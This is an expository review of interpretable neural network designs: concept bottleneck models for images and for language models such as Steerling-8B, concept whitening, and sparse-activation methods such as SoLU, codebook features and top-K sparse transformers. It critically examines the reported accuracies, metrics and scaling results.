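Labelling every image with 112 attributes is expensive, and many fields have no such labels. Since about 2023, researchers have often asked a language model to list the visual features of each class. A vision-language model such as CLIP, which represents images and text as vectors in the same space, then scores how well each listed feature fits each image. In *What's in the Bottle?*, Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 100 studies of concept bottlenecks and described a clear shift towards such methods. Most of those studies are about image classification, but developers have also built concept bottlenecks into language models such as Steerling-8B.

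De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026, *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*) found that generated concept lists for photographs of skin lesions included "warm to the touch", which no photograph can show, and "medical report", which was not in the images. Automatic labelling can also introduce leakage. VLG-CBM, for example, looked for each concept only in images of the classes for which the language model had suggested it. A concept marked present only in pictures of one species is nearly the same as the species label. When De Santis and colleagues replaced the concepts with random words, the method still matched the unconstrained network while using only one or two concepts per prediction.

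### The linearity problem

Random words can work just as well for an algebraic reason. Suppose an image model summarises a photograph as two numbers, *a* and *b*, and two concept units compute *a* + *b* and *a* − *b*. Half the sum of the two units is *a*, and half their difference is *b*, so a linear predictor can recover both numbers whatever the units are named.

If the concept scores are *W*₁*h*, where *h* is the image model's output vector, and the predictor multiplies them by *W*₂, the result is *W*₂*W*₁*h*. Because *W*₂*W*₁ is itself a single weight table, the model can be any linear classifier of *h* if it has enough concepts pointing in different directions. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) shows that a number of random concepts proportional to the number of entries in *h* is enough to keep the classes separable. As a remedy, the paper splits the classification into a tree of smaller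 decisions, each with its own concepts, which multiplies the number of random concepts needed by the number of decisions.

In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) call this the linearity problem and demonstrate it on ImageNet100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. Linear bottlenecks reached more than 85% accuracy whether their concepts were random strings such as "yeoxs" or terms from Roman law. Their fix, part of a package called CBM-Suite, puts a ReLU between two linear layers in the encoder so that the encoder and predictor no longer reduce to a single matrix. With random strings, accuracy then dropped by about 25 points.

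The drop shows that the concept set now matters, but accuracy with meaningless names is still roughly 60%, compared with 1% for guessing. A ReLU prevents the weight tables from merging, but it does not stop the encoder from passing on information unrelated to the names. Tapli and colleagues call for further tests of leakage.

The repair also reduces accuracy, so they train the final classifier partly to imitate a linear classifier that uses the image model's output directly. This raised accuracy from 82.3% to 85.5% on ImageNet100 and from 33.6% to 35.4% on Places365, a dataset of scenes. The linear classifier reached 91.3% and 47.3%, respectively.

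CBM-Suite includes a check that engineers can run before training. It takes the 100 phrases that best fit an image and calculates the entropy of their scores, which is low when a few phrases stand out and reaches a maximum of about 4.61 when all fit equally well. On ImageNet100, generated concepts scored 3.66, Roman law concepts 4.50 and random strings 4.57. But on CUB, the human-chosen attributes scored 4.31, close to the 4.49 for Roman law concepts. The check depends on how well the vision-language model recognises the concepts, and it may undervalue a good list of fine details.

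In *Enhancing Performance of Explainable AI Models with Constrained Concept Refinement*, Liang, Michielssen and Fattahi (2025) start each concept as the vector for its phrase. Training can move the vector to raise accuracy, but only within a set distance of the start, much as Gacto and colleagues limited how far tuning could move the peak of a fuzzy set. Liang and colleagues report better accuracy than earlier explainable methods on several image benchmarks, with less computation. How well each concept still matches its name depends on the limit. If two phrases have vectors of length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.9, the vectors are about 0.45 apart, so a concept that moves by more than 0.22 can end up closer to the other phrase than to its own.

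### Concepts taken from the trained network

A language model can only guess which features will be useful for a task, while a network trained on the task has already found some. De Santis and colleagues, working at MIT and the Politecnico di Milano, build the bottleneck from those features:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on the activations of the finished network, to obtain candidate features.
2. Show a language model that accepts images, GPT-4.1, ten images that activate each feature and ten that do not, and ask it for a name.
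3. Have the same model mark the named concept as present or absent in about 1,000 images.
4. Train a concept layer on these marks, and a linear predictor with few nonzero weights on the concept layer.

In the third step, the new layer learns the marked concept instead of copying the autoencoder feature that suggested it, because a name is only a hypothesis about what a feature responds to. Naming and marking cost about 16 cents per concept, or roughly $420 for the 2,648 concepts used on ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

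De Santis and colleagues compare methods at the same number of contributing concepts, defined as the fewest that together supply 95% of the evidence for or against a class. If four concepts contribute 6, 3.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the number is two. With an average of five, their model reached 72.2% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 62.2% for an earlier method with generated concepts and 76.2% for the original network. On CUB, real concepts clearly beat random words when three to five contributed, but the two did about equally well with ten or more. So a short explanation is better evidence that the prediction depended on the named concepts, and it is also easier to read.

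### Concept whitening

A network can also have named units without a bottleneck. Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, constrain the axes of a layer. Their module first whitens the layer's activations, shifting and mixing the units until each has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 and no two are correlated. Whitened activations stay white under any rotation, which is the same freedom that let a layer mix French text and program code without performing worse. Concept whitening uses this freedom to choose the rotation under which example images of each concept activate that concept's own axis as strongly as possible. Training alternates this step with ordinary training on the task.

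People need to supply example images for each concept, but they don't have to label the main dataset. The network can still use the remaining, unnamed axes, so an incomplete list of concepts need not reduce accuracy, and Chen, Bei and Rudin report no loss of predictive performance. However, later layers can rely on the unnamed axes without limit, so the named axes explain only part of a prediction.

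Whitening is also poorly suited to concepts that occur together. Beds and pillows often appear in the same photographs, but whitening forces their axes to be uncorrelated. If the two concepts have a correlation of 0.8 and both axes correlate equally well with their own concepts, that correlation cannot exceed about 0.89.

### The accuracy gap on named datasets

The table compares recent bottleneck models with unconstrained models from the same studies. Among its datasets, ISIC2018 contains images of skin lesions in seven categories, and aPY contains images of varied objects and animals.

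| Dataset | Bottleneck | Accuracy | Unconstrained | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | De Santis and colleagues, five concepts | 73.7% | 76.7% | 3.0 |
| CUB | Galliamov and colleagues, vectors with term | 77.3% | 91.9% | 14.6 |
| ISIC2018 | De Santis and colleagues, five concepts | 72.8% | 79.4% | 6.6 |
| ImageNet | De Santis and colleagues, five concepts | 72.2% | 76.2% | 4.0 |
| ImageNet100 | Tapli and colleagues, ResNet-50 | 85.5% | 91.3% | 5.8 |
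| ImageNet100 | Tapli and colleagues, Perception Encoder | 96.1% | 96.6% | 0.4 |
| Places365 | Tapli and colleagues, ResNet-50 | 35.4% | 47.3% | 11.9 |
| AwA2 | Galliamov and colleagues, vectors with term | 88.6% | 89.3% | 0.7 |
| aPY | Galliamov and colleagues, vectors with term | 87.7% | 86.6% | −1.1 |

The two CUB rows show how much the gap depends on the unconstrained network used for comparison. The more accurate bottleneck has the larger gap because it is compared with a much stronger one, so a small gap can simply mean that the reference model is weak.

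On ImageNet100, replacing ResNet-50 with the newer Perception Encoder and using a different vision-language model to score the concepts reduced the gap from 5.8 points to 0.4. Better image models may make named concepts easier to detect, or their outputs may carry more information about the class through any set of scores, whatever the names. Tapli and colleagues ran their random-string test with ResNet-50, and repeating it with Perception Encoder would help separate the two explanations.

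## Concept bottlenecks in language models

A list of 112 attributes covers much of the information a bird classifier needs. Nobody can write a complete list of concepts for a language model, because it has to choose words on any subject. Developers have either limited the model to a narrow task or combined a very long list of concepts with unnamed units for everything else.

### Text classification with a few hundred concepts

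*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) describes CB-LLM, a model built for tasks such as sorting news stories by topic. Sun and colleagues asked ChatGPT for concepts typical of each class and got 208 to 476 concepts per dataset. A separate model scored how close each text was in meaning to each concept. Sun and colleagues then trained a concept layer to reproduce those scores, and a linear predictor with few nonzero weights to choose the class.

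They also corrected the scores before training by setting a text's score for a concept to zero if ChatGPT had proposed that concept for a different class.

| Dataset | Uncorrected scores | Corrected scores | Conventional model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (film reviews) | 90.1% | 94.1% | 94.6% |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 93.1% | 98.1% | 97.8% |
| AGNews (news topics) | 90.1% | 94.5% | 95.1% |
| DBpedia (encyclopedia topics) | 98.3% | 99.3% | 99.2% |

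With the correction, CB-LLM matched the conventional model's accuracy. But the correction also makes the concept labels depend on the answer, as VLG-CBM's labelling did for images. If "weak plot" is on the list for negative reviews and a favourable review mentions a weak plot, the training target becomes zero, so the unit learns something closer to "weak plot, in a negative review". Some corrections surely remove real scoring errors, but the accuracy figures don't show how much of the benefit comes from this and how much from concept leakage. Sun and colleagues had crowd workers check each unit's name against the texts that activated it most. Those texts would mostly come from the class the concept was listed under, so the check was unlikely to reveal that the unit also depended on the class.

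Sun and colleagues also made a version that generates text, which they used to build a chatbot that detects toxic requests. According to *Concept Layers* (2025), the approach is limited because it needs an outside language model to supply the concepts, handles only one task at a time, and constrains only the last layer.

### Labelling a training corpus with 33,732 concepts

Guide Labs, a company that develops interpretable models, released Steerling-8B in February 2026. It has about 8 billion parameters and is meant for general text. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) calls it the largest publicly available language model that is interpretable by design. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe how the company built it, starting with a concept library called Atlas:

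1. Split 6.6 million documents into 44 million chunks of roughly 150 to 256 tokens, and have a language model tag each chunk with its topic, purpose, tone and minor details. This produced 14 million different tags.
2. Group the tags into 80,000 clusters by similarity of meaning, and discard about 17,000 clusters that do not hang together.
3. Have the language model name and describe each remaining cluster, then merge near-duplicates.
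4. Train a smaller model to recognise the resulting concepts, and use it to label all 11 billion chunks of the training corpus.

The final list has 33,732 entries, nearly all of them topics. About 80 describe tone, 38 record references to demographic groups and 8 concern alignment.

The labels are rough. A language model rated how well the assigned concepts fitted held-out chunks on a scale from 1 to 5, where 2 means that the connection is only superficial and 3 that the concept is moderately present. The average was 2.94. Madsen and colleagues count a 2 as a success because they wanted to miss as few concepts as possible. People who rated smaller samples from the earlier stages gave scores about 0.4 higher than the language model's.

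### Do people recognise the concepts?

A language model can give a fluent name to a meaningless cluster, so Madsen and colleagues tested the names on people. For each of 100 concepts, they listed the words that were unusually common in chunks with that label, using the ratio

lift = P(word | concept) / P(word).

Nine annotators saw only these words. They suggested a name and rated whether the words formed a recognisable concept. Across 303 responses, they rated the words as a recognisable concept 55% of the time, as borderline 27% and as incoherent or noisy 17%.

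Eight annotators then rated, out of 5, how well different names fitted the words for 34 of the concepts, without knowing where each name came from. Atlas names averaged 3.98 and names written by people averaged 3.50. Names borrowed from similar concepts scored lower, at 2.72 for those closest in meaning and 2.08 for neighbours in a library classification.

The comparison somewhat favours the language model, because it had seen 50 to 100 tags from the cluster and the human writers had seen only the word list. The result is still good evidence that most Atlas names describe a real pattern in the text. However, the annotators never saw Steerling's activations, so the study does not test whether a unit named "Mediterranean cuisine" responds to Mediterranean cuisine.

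### Splitting the hidden state into three parts

At each position in a text, Steerling's 32 layers produce a hidden state *h*, a vector of 4,096 numbers. A conventional language model takes the dot product of *h* with a vector *W* for each token in the vocabulary, and the result is that token's score. Steerling's concept module first splits the hidden state:

*h* = *k* + *u* + ε.

The known part, *k*, is a sum of learned vectors, one per Atlas concept, each multiplied by that concept's activation between 0 and 1. The unknown part, *u*, is a similar sum over 101,196 concepts that have no labels and that the network works out for itself. The residual, ε, is whatever remains. Because the scoring step is linear, every token's score is the exact sum

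*k*·*W* + *u*·*W* + ε·*W*.

Suppose the hidden state is (3, 2), the vector for the token "goal" is (1, 1) and the vector for "vote" is (1, −1). One known concept, "football", has the vector (2, 1) and an activation of 0.9. One unknown concept has the vector (1, 1) and an activation of 0.8.

| Part | Vector | Score for "goal" | Score for "vote" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known ("football") | (1.8, 0.9) | 2.7 | 0.9 |
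| Unknown | (0.8, 0.8) | 1.6 | 0 |
| Residual | (0.4, 0.3) | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Total | (3, 2) | 5.0 | 1.0 |

"Goal" leads by 4 points, 1.8 of which come from "football". In the finished model, at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts contribute at each position, so a person could read the whole list.

The sum would be exact even if the concepts were useless or their vectors were random. If the "football" unit failed to detect the topic and had an activation of only 0.1, the known part would contribute 0.3 to "goal" and the residual 3.1, and the total would still be 5.0. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that the three parts always add up to the original hidden state. The module in the finished model therefore blocks no information, unlike the original concept bottleneck. Whether the split is informative depends on how training has shaped the parts.

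The sum also begins at the last layer, so it can show that an "arithmetic" concept raised the score of the answer "7", but not how the preceding layers computed that answer. The "arithmetic" concept has one fixed vector, so it always raises the scores of the same digits in the same proportions. If the right answer changes from 7 to 8 while the topic stays the same, other concepts or the residual must account for the change. Madsen and colleagues say they do not claim to make the whole model understandable.

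### Four losses and a schedule of true labels

Steerling is a diffusion language model, so it learns by filling in hidden tokens. It generates text in blocks of 64 tokens and can fill in the tokens within each block in any order. The main loss measures its errors on the hidden tokens, and three more losses shape the concept module.

The concept loss compares activations with the Atlas labels. A label applies to a whole chunk, so training first combines the activations *kₜ* at the chunk's hidden tokens into the probability that the concept appears at least once:

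1 − Π(1 − *kₜ*).

One strong activation satisfies this loss, but so do many weak ones. If a unit has an activation of 0.05 at each of 100 tokens, the combined probability is 0.994, so the unit has the right value for the chunk without marking where the concept occurs.

The reconstruction loss trains the unknown part to equal the hidden state minus the known part computed from the true labels. The independence loss penalises correlation between the known and unknown parts so that the unlabelled concepts don't duplicate the labelled ones. Both losses adjust only the unknown units. All four losses have equal weight during the main training run.

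Concept activations are unreliable at the start of training, and the main loss could also cause leakage. Steerling's training therefore begins by always building the known part from the true labels instead of the concept activations. The share built this way falls to one half by the middle of the main run and stays there, then falls to zero during a final phase of 150 billion tokens. Training replaces the unknown part's prediction with its target on a similar schedule. It also drops the residual at random, 10% of the time in the main run and 30% in the final phase, so that the network learns to rely on it less.

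The schedule affects readability. In a smaller test model, Madsen and colleagues let the share of true labels fall to zero early in training. Language performance did not change, but a 1-to-5 score for how well concept vectors matched their names stalled near 2.6, compared with about 3.7 when the share stayed at one half.

### How much of a prediction passes through known concepts?

Madsen and colleagues measure the concepts' share of a score as

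(|*k*·*W*| + |*u*·*W*|) / (|*k*·*W*| + |*u*·*W*| + |ε·*W*|).

For "goal" in the example, this is 4.3/5.0, or 0.86. Steerling averaged 0.876 after the final phase.

This figure combines known and unknown concepts. In the example, "football" alone accounts for 54% of the score. If the known and unknown contributions were swapped, the known share would fall to 32%, but the published measure would not change. Madsen and colleagues give no separate figure for known concepts, so readers cannot tell how much of Steerling's output depends on concepts that people named in advance. People can try to name the other 101,196 concepts after training, but those names would be guesses.

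Taking absolute values can also hide cancellation. If the known part contributed +5, the unknown part −5 and the residual +1, the concepts' share would be 0.91, even though the known and unknown parts cancel and the final score comes entirely from the residual.

Removing the residual is a more direct test, but the results are mixed. Guide Labs' release post, *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports only a small effect on several benchmarks when the finished model runs without it. But when Madsen and colleagues trained a smaller model with no residual from the start, it did clearly worse. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose sensible endings and where guessing scores 25%, it levelled off at about 31%, compared with 36% for the version with a residual. Steerling may have learned to work without the residual because training sometimes removed it, but the smaller model evidently needed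 one to learn well.

### What the readability metrics measure

Besides the concepts' share, Madsen and colleagues track three metrics:

| Metric | After main run | After final phase | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Dependence between known and unknown parts (lower is better) | 1.91 | 1.55 | 2.86 |
| Concepts' share (higher is better) | 0.851 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
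| Match between vector and name, 1 to 5 (higher is better) | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

The reported concept loss of 0.002 provides little evidence about whether Steerling detects concepts, because almost every concept is absent from almost every chunk. The labelling model assigned about eight concepts to each held-out chunk. At that rate, a model that gave every concept the same average probability, regardless of the text, would have a loss of about 0.0023, which rounds to the reported figure.

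Guide Labs gives better evidence, an AUC of 96.2%. This is the chance that a concept gets a higher activation where it is present than where it is absent. Guessing would give 50%. But the list of concepts is so long that, if the figure also holds for different concepts within one chunk, about 1,280 absent concepts would on average rank above a present one.

A language model rates how well each concept's name fits the tokens that the concept's vector promotes most. A rating of 3 means that a significant number of the tokens are off-topic, and 4 means that most fit. Steerling's typical concept scores between 3 and 4. The same model wrote the Atlas tags and names, and Madsen and colleagues do not report checking these particular ratings against people's.

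All four metrics improved with compute in the smaller models, but the forecasts for Steerling are less reliable. Madsen and colleagues emphasise that its known and unknown parts were more independent than expected, with a dependence of 1.55 against a forecast of 2.16 based only on total compute. Their other forecast, which used model size and training tokens separately and fitted the smaller models better, was 0.62. By that forecast, the two parts were considerably less independent than expected.

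### Does the cost grow with scale?

Madsen and colleagues trained conventional and diffusion models with and without the concept module. They looked for the model size with the lowest loss at each of four compute budgets, then fitted curves in which loss is proportional to a power of compute.

| Family | Exponent for loss | Exponent for best model size | Estimated loss at unlimited compute |
|---|---|---|---|
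| Conventional | −0.060 | 0.53 | 1.86 |
| Conventional with concepts | −0.070 | 0.62 | 1.19 |
| Diffusion | −0.053 | 0.63 | 2.66 |
| Diffusion with concepts | −0.072 | 0.69 | 1.94 |

In both pairs of models, the loss falls faster with compute when the concept module is included, and the 90% intervals for the fitted slopes do not overlap. With each tenfold increase in compute, the loss of the concept models falls by about 2% relative to the conventional models and about 4% relative to the diffusion models. Guide Labs' online summary, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), instead describes "the same slope and a small constant gap".

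If this trend continued, the concept models would eventually be better, but the trend has a simpler explanation. The concept list is the same length at every model size, so it takes up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest model and 4% in Steerling. Madsen and colleagues point out that this handicaps the smallest models and makes the curve look steeper. The estimates for unlimited compute are too uncertain to settle the matter, with an interval of about 0.14 to 2.47 for diffusion with concepts.

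The tests also cover a narrower range of compute than claimed. Madsen and colleagues refer to three orders of magnitude, but their listed budgets run from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations without the module and from 10¹⁹ to 3 × 10²⁰ with it. The two ranges overlap by only a factor of ten. Within that overlap, they show the gap only as the distance between plotted curves and give no number for it at any budget.

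The company did not train an 8-billion-parameter model without the concept module on the same data as Steerling, which would have directly measured how much the module raises the loss. It used smaller concept models to forecast a loss of 2.61 for Steerling, and the actual loss was 2.72, which is fairly close after a 250-fold increase in compute. This shows that the losses of concept models are predictable, but not how far they are above those of ordinary models.

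The results show no sign that the bottleneck's penalty grows, but they cover only a short range and a fixed list of concepts. A longer list could change that. Madsen and colleagues hope to reach millions of concepts. At Steerling's width, a million known concepts would need about 8 billion parameters, as many as the whole model has now, unless the tables were compressed.

### Benchmarks against ordinary models

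Steerling averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks. The comparison models had about 2 to 16 times as much training compute.

| Model | Compute relative to Steerling | Average of seven tests | Average without the two maths tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1 | 51.6% | 61.8% |
| LLaMA2 7B | 2 | 48.2% | 64.0% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 2 | 49.3% | 64.3% |
| LLaDA 8B | 2 | 61.8% | 66.1% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 4 | 67.3% | 76.9% |
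| Gemma 1 7B | 5 | 60.4% | 70.4% |
| LLaMA3 8B | 16 | 60.0% | 71.1% |

The other six models average 57.8%, so Steerling is about 11% below them, in line with the company's figure of roughly 10%. Its lead over LLaMA2 and DeepSeek comes entirely from the maths tests. The final training phase included extra mathematics, and Steerling's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, rose from 14% to 44%. LLaDA, the closest counterpart because it is also a diffusion model, scores 10 points higher than Steerling and used about twice the compute.

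The gap is wider after training to follow instructions. Steerling averaged 33.6% on six benchmarks, 26% lower than the 45.4% average for five similar models. The models differ in data, training methods and compute, so this comparison does not show that the concept module caused the gap.

### Correcting errors through the concepts

Madsen and colleagues tested steering by adding a concept's vector to the hidden state while the model wrote. A language model rated the text from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept and for fluency. Over 72 concepts, the steered model scored 1.25 for presence and 1.06 for fluency after the final phase. An earlier version, prompted with the concept's name instead, scored 0.91 and 1.59. Steering produced more of the concept but less fluent text, and the combined scores were almost equal.

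Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, independently tested Steerling on medical messages, some of which described hazards that needed urgent attention. In 132 hazardous cases written by a physician, the model detected 47 hazards and missed 85. The researchers then overrode the activations of 20 concepts associated with each type of hazard. The best simple setting corrected 17 of the misses but lost 25 of the correct detections. Overriding random concepts instead corrected 26 and lost 29, and the difference was not statistically significant.

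Steerling may use 32 of its 33,732 concepts at each position, so its design would produce low activations for almost all of them. Basu and colleagues found that 99.92% of the activations were below 0.01, and suggest that the concepts therefore contribute almost nothing. But the remaining 0.08% corresponds to about 27 concepts, close to the 32 allowed, and these could still have a large effect.

Chance may explain many of the changed answers. Basu and colleagues generated the original answers by random sampling, and they list no condition in which they only generated the answers again. If each new answer had a 36% chance of detecting a hazard, regardless of the original answer, resampling alone would correct 36% of the misses and lose 64% of the detections. With random concepts, the actual figures were 31% and 62%.

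Steerling was also poor at the task to begin with. Across all 400 cases, it flagged 35% of the hazards and 30% of the harmless messages. The version released in February was a base model, not trained to follow instructions. The test does not support the idea that a doctor could correct Steerling through its concepts, but the model had little medical judgement to correct.

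## Sparse activations: letting few units fire at once

Limiting how many units can be active on any one input requires no labels or list of concepts. Designers hope the limit will lead the network to give each feature its own unit. Most of this research concerns the feed-forward layers of language models. Such a layer computes many unit activations from the vector that represents a token, converts them into an update, and adds it to the vector.

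### Why a limit should separate features

In superposition, each feature occupies several units. Suppose every feature occupies four units and six features are present in a token. If the features do not overlap, they need 24 active units, compared with six if each had its own unit. A limit of eight active units would leave room for only two of the spread-out features. The network can represent more features at once by giving each its own unit, provided the layer has enough units. Designers therefore usually combine the limit with a much wider layer.

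Features can still share units under this limit. A layer with 8,192 units and eight active at a time has about 5 × 10²⁶ possible combinations. The network could represent each feature with a combination of units, so that every unit helped represent many features. This works badly when several features occur together, because only eight units can be active in total.

### Penalties, top-K and competition

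The oldest method is a soft constraint. An L1 penalty adds

λ Σ |*aᵢ*|

to the loss, where *aᵢ* is the activation of unit *i*. The vectors (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) have the same length, but the penalty is λ for the first and 2λ for the second, so it favours concentrating a feature on one unit. The network can also lower the penalty without becoming sparser. If it divides every activation by ten and multiplies the outgoing weights by ten, the output stays the same and the penalty falls by 90%. Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, tried an L1 penalty on language models trained on chess games. They found it hard to tune and ineffective at reducing the number of active units.

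A top-K layer imposes a hard constraint. It computes

*V*out · TopK(ReLU(*V*in *x*)),

where *x* is the token's vector, *V*in and *V*out are weight tables, and TopK keeps the *K* largest activations and sets the rest to zero. Rescaling the activations gains nothing here. The main difficulty is that a unit that never makes the top *K* receives no training signal and stays inactive, or "dead".

Designers can also make the units compete. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the usual activation function with

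SoLU(*x*)ᵢ = *xᵢ* · exp(*xᵢ*) / Σ exp(*xⱼ*).

The fraction is large for a unit that exceeds the others and small for the rest. The input (4, 0, 0, 0) becomes about (3.8, 0, 0, 0), while (2, 2, 2, 2), which has the same length, shrinks to (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5).

### SoLU and the features that normalisation let through

SoLU alone seemed to make units much more readable, but models using it performed like ordinary ones 30–50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues recovered the performance by following SoLU with layer normalisation, which subtracts the activations' average and divides by their standard deviation. Across models of up to 64 layers and about 50 billion parameters, the loss then stayed within about 0.01 of the ordinary models' loss, which ranged from 1.6 to 3.

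To measure readability, some of the researchers looked at about 20 text excerpts on which a unit was strongly active, without knowing which model the unit came from. They called the unit readable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. With SoLU and the extra normalisation, the share of readable units rose from about 35% to 60% in models of 1 to 40 layers. At 64 layers, it rose from 33% to 42%, which could easily be chance with 60 units sampled from each model. A 16-layer model with the extra normalisation but without SoLU showed about half the improvement.

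The normalisation also let the network avoid the constraint. In a layer of eight units, for example, one feature might set a single unit to 4 and another might set four units to 2 each, so that both vectors have length 4. SoLU leaves the first feature at about 3.5 but reduces each of the second's four activations to 0.44. Layer normalisation then rescales both vectors to the same length, so later layers receive the spread-out feature at full strength, even though someone who inspects the units before the normalisation sees only faint activity.

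The competition has no effect on the model's output, because SoLU divides all the activations by the same total and normalisation cancels any common factor. Elhage and colleagues point out that the network is equivalent to one with the activation *x* · exp(*x*), in which the units do not compete. One of the researchers sorted about a thousand excerpts for a unit that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". After normalisation, its weak activations were much more often unrelated to those words. This check was informal and not blinded, but its result is consistent with the mathematics.

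The researchers later added a note that they had become more pessimistic about their readability measure because it covers only strong activations. The 60% figure is therefore the share of units with recognisable peaks, and some of those units may have had more than one meaning.

### Codes that are either on or off

One way to keep features from being hidden in weak activations is to remove those activations. Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, gave each layer a codebook, a learned list of vectors called codes. The layer compares its activation vector *a* with every code *c* using the cosine similarity, *a*·*c* / (|*a*||*c*|), and replaces *a* with the sum of the *k* most similar codes, so no code can be weakly active. The researchers added codebooks to trained models and continued training, with an extra loss that penalized the distance between each codebook's input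 and output.

The table gives their results on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

| Model | Loss | Next-token accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 410 million parameters, no codebook | 2.41 | 50.5% |
| Same, 64 codes per attention head | 2.55 | 48.4% |
| Same, 8 codes per attention head | 2.74 | 46.7% |
| Same, 100 codes per feed-forward layer | 3.03 | 42.5% |
| 160 million parameters, no codebook | 2.72 | 46.8% |

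With eight codes per attention head, the larger model did about as well as an ordinary model less than half its size. The feed-forward codebook hurt performance even more. Splitting it into 16 groups with 64 codes each reduced the loss to 2.57, but a reader would have to consider about a thousand active codes per token.

Tamkin and colleagues also trained a small model on sequences from an artificial machine with 100 states. Individual codes identified states with an average precision of 97.1%, compared with 70.5% for the best neurons at the same recall. But the model they examined, which used one code at a time, produced valid transitions between states only 64% of the time, while the original model did so 97% of the time. With 128 codes active, the rate was 96%. More recent designs have mostly returned to graded activations.

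### One active unit can still have two meanings

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained models in which only one unit could be active at a time. This made superposition impossible, but individual units still responded to several features.

They explain the result with a model that has one unit, which is either on or off. The data contain four equally common features, A to D. Exactly one is present at a time, and each determines a different next token. If the unit responds only to A, the model predicts that token perfectly but has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, so its average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the unit responds to both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens, but its loss is lower, at ln 2 or about 0.69, so training favours the polysemantic unit.

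Bricken and colleagues concluded that architectural changes could not make a language model fully monosemantic, and turned to dictionary learning. But their example depends on having too few units. With three units, at most one of them active, A, B and C could each have their own unit, and D could be represented by all three being inactive. The loss would then be zero. Real text has far more than four features, so some sharing of units probably remains at any practical width, but a wide layer might greatly reduce it.

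### Eight active units out of 8,192

*Sparse Transformer* tests this combination of width and sparsity. Its language models have five layers and represent each token with 256 numbers. The feed-forward layers have *M* × 256 units, with a top-K limit after the ReLU. The researchers trained 35 models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, using seven values of *M* from 1 to 64 and either no limit or a limit of 8, 16, 32 or 64 active units. Every 1,000 training steps, they gave new random weights to units that were almost never active.

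The main model uses *M* = 32 and *K* = 8, so about one unit in a thousand is active in each layer. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to give 100 random units an automated interpretation score. They used the detection variant, in which guessing would score 0.5.

| Model | Units per layer | Active units | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 |
| Ordinary, same width | 8,192 | no limit | 0.667 |
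| Ordinary, same loss | 1,024 | no limit | 0.605 |
| Ordinary, narrow | 256 | no limit | 0.565 |

The comparison at equal width shows that most of the improvement came from the limit. One unit responds to planning verbs, another to loud noises and another to the moral at the end of a story.

The score still favours strong activations, because the researchers sampled active excerpts in proportion to activation strength. Their displays for 20 random units also include weaker examples, some of which are harder to explain. One unit is most active on the colon or dash before a surprise, as in "something they had never seen before:". It is also active, at about a tenth of its peak, in a sentence about regretting a thrown telephone.

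The researchers also traced how the model completes "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to". Eleven units were enough to keep about 95% of the probability of "eat". When they set a unit that tracks hunger to a strongly negative value, "eat" and "ate" became less likely, while "spin" and "point" became more likely. This supports the unit's label, although a unit that follows a ReLU is never negative in normal use.

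### How much width offsets the limit

Across the 35 models, the researchers fitted the validation loss with a power law:

*L* = 1.696 · *M*^(−0.038) · *K*^(−0.015).

To keep the loss constant when the limit falls from *K*₁ to *K*₂, the width must grow by a factor of

*M*₂ / *M*₁ = (*K*₁ / *K*₂)^(0.015/0.038) ≈ (*K*₁ / *K*₂)^0.39.

Halving the number of active units therefore requires about 1.3 times the width. Going from 64 active units to 16 requires 1.7 times the width, and going from 64 to 8 requires 2.3 times. By this formula, the main model should have the same loss as one with *M* = 14 and *K* = 64.

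These factors are approximate. For the step from 64 to 8, the ends of the 95% intervals for the two exponents give factors from 1.9 to 3.0. The formula also predicts a loss of 1.441 for the main model, whose actual loss is 1.466. That 1.7% error is more than half of the 3.2% change in loss that the formula predicts between *K* = 64 and *K* = 8. All the models used the same random seed, so the fit does not show how much results vary between runs.

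Removing the limit entirely makes a larger difference. The ordinary model reaches the same loss with *M* = 4, so the sparse model needed eight times as many units. Further widening may bring diminishing returns, because with eight active units, the share of dead units rose from 3.5% at *M* = 32 to 22.9% at *M* = 64.

A wider layer also takes more computation, because it has to calculate all 8,192 activations to find the eight largest. Even if the sparse model skips inactive units when computing each layer's output, its feed-forward layers need about four times as many multiplications as those of the ordinary model with the same loss.

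### Compressing readable units into fewer

The researchers also used the sparse model to watch readable units become polysemantic. They trained a smaller layer, with 1,024 units and no limit on activity, to reproduce the outputs of one of the model's feed-forward layers from the same inputs. The smaller layer's squared error, normalised by the sparse layer's outputs, was 7.8%.

They then recorded which new units were active when each original unit was. About 20 new units accounted for 80% of the activity associated with a typical original unit, while a typical new unit drew 80% of its activity from about 150 original ones. The second number largely follows from the first, because if each of the 8,192 original units is spread over 20 of the 1,024 new units, each new unit receives about 160 original ones on average. One new unit combined four unrelated patterns, including body parts after "own"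 and expressions of time after "upon".

The mixing had some structure. Original units that were often active together tended to share the same new units. The new units' weights also resembled weighted averages of the original weights, with a cosine similarity of about 0.60, compared with 0.15 for shuffled matches.

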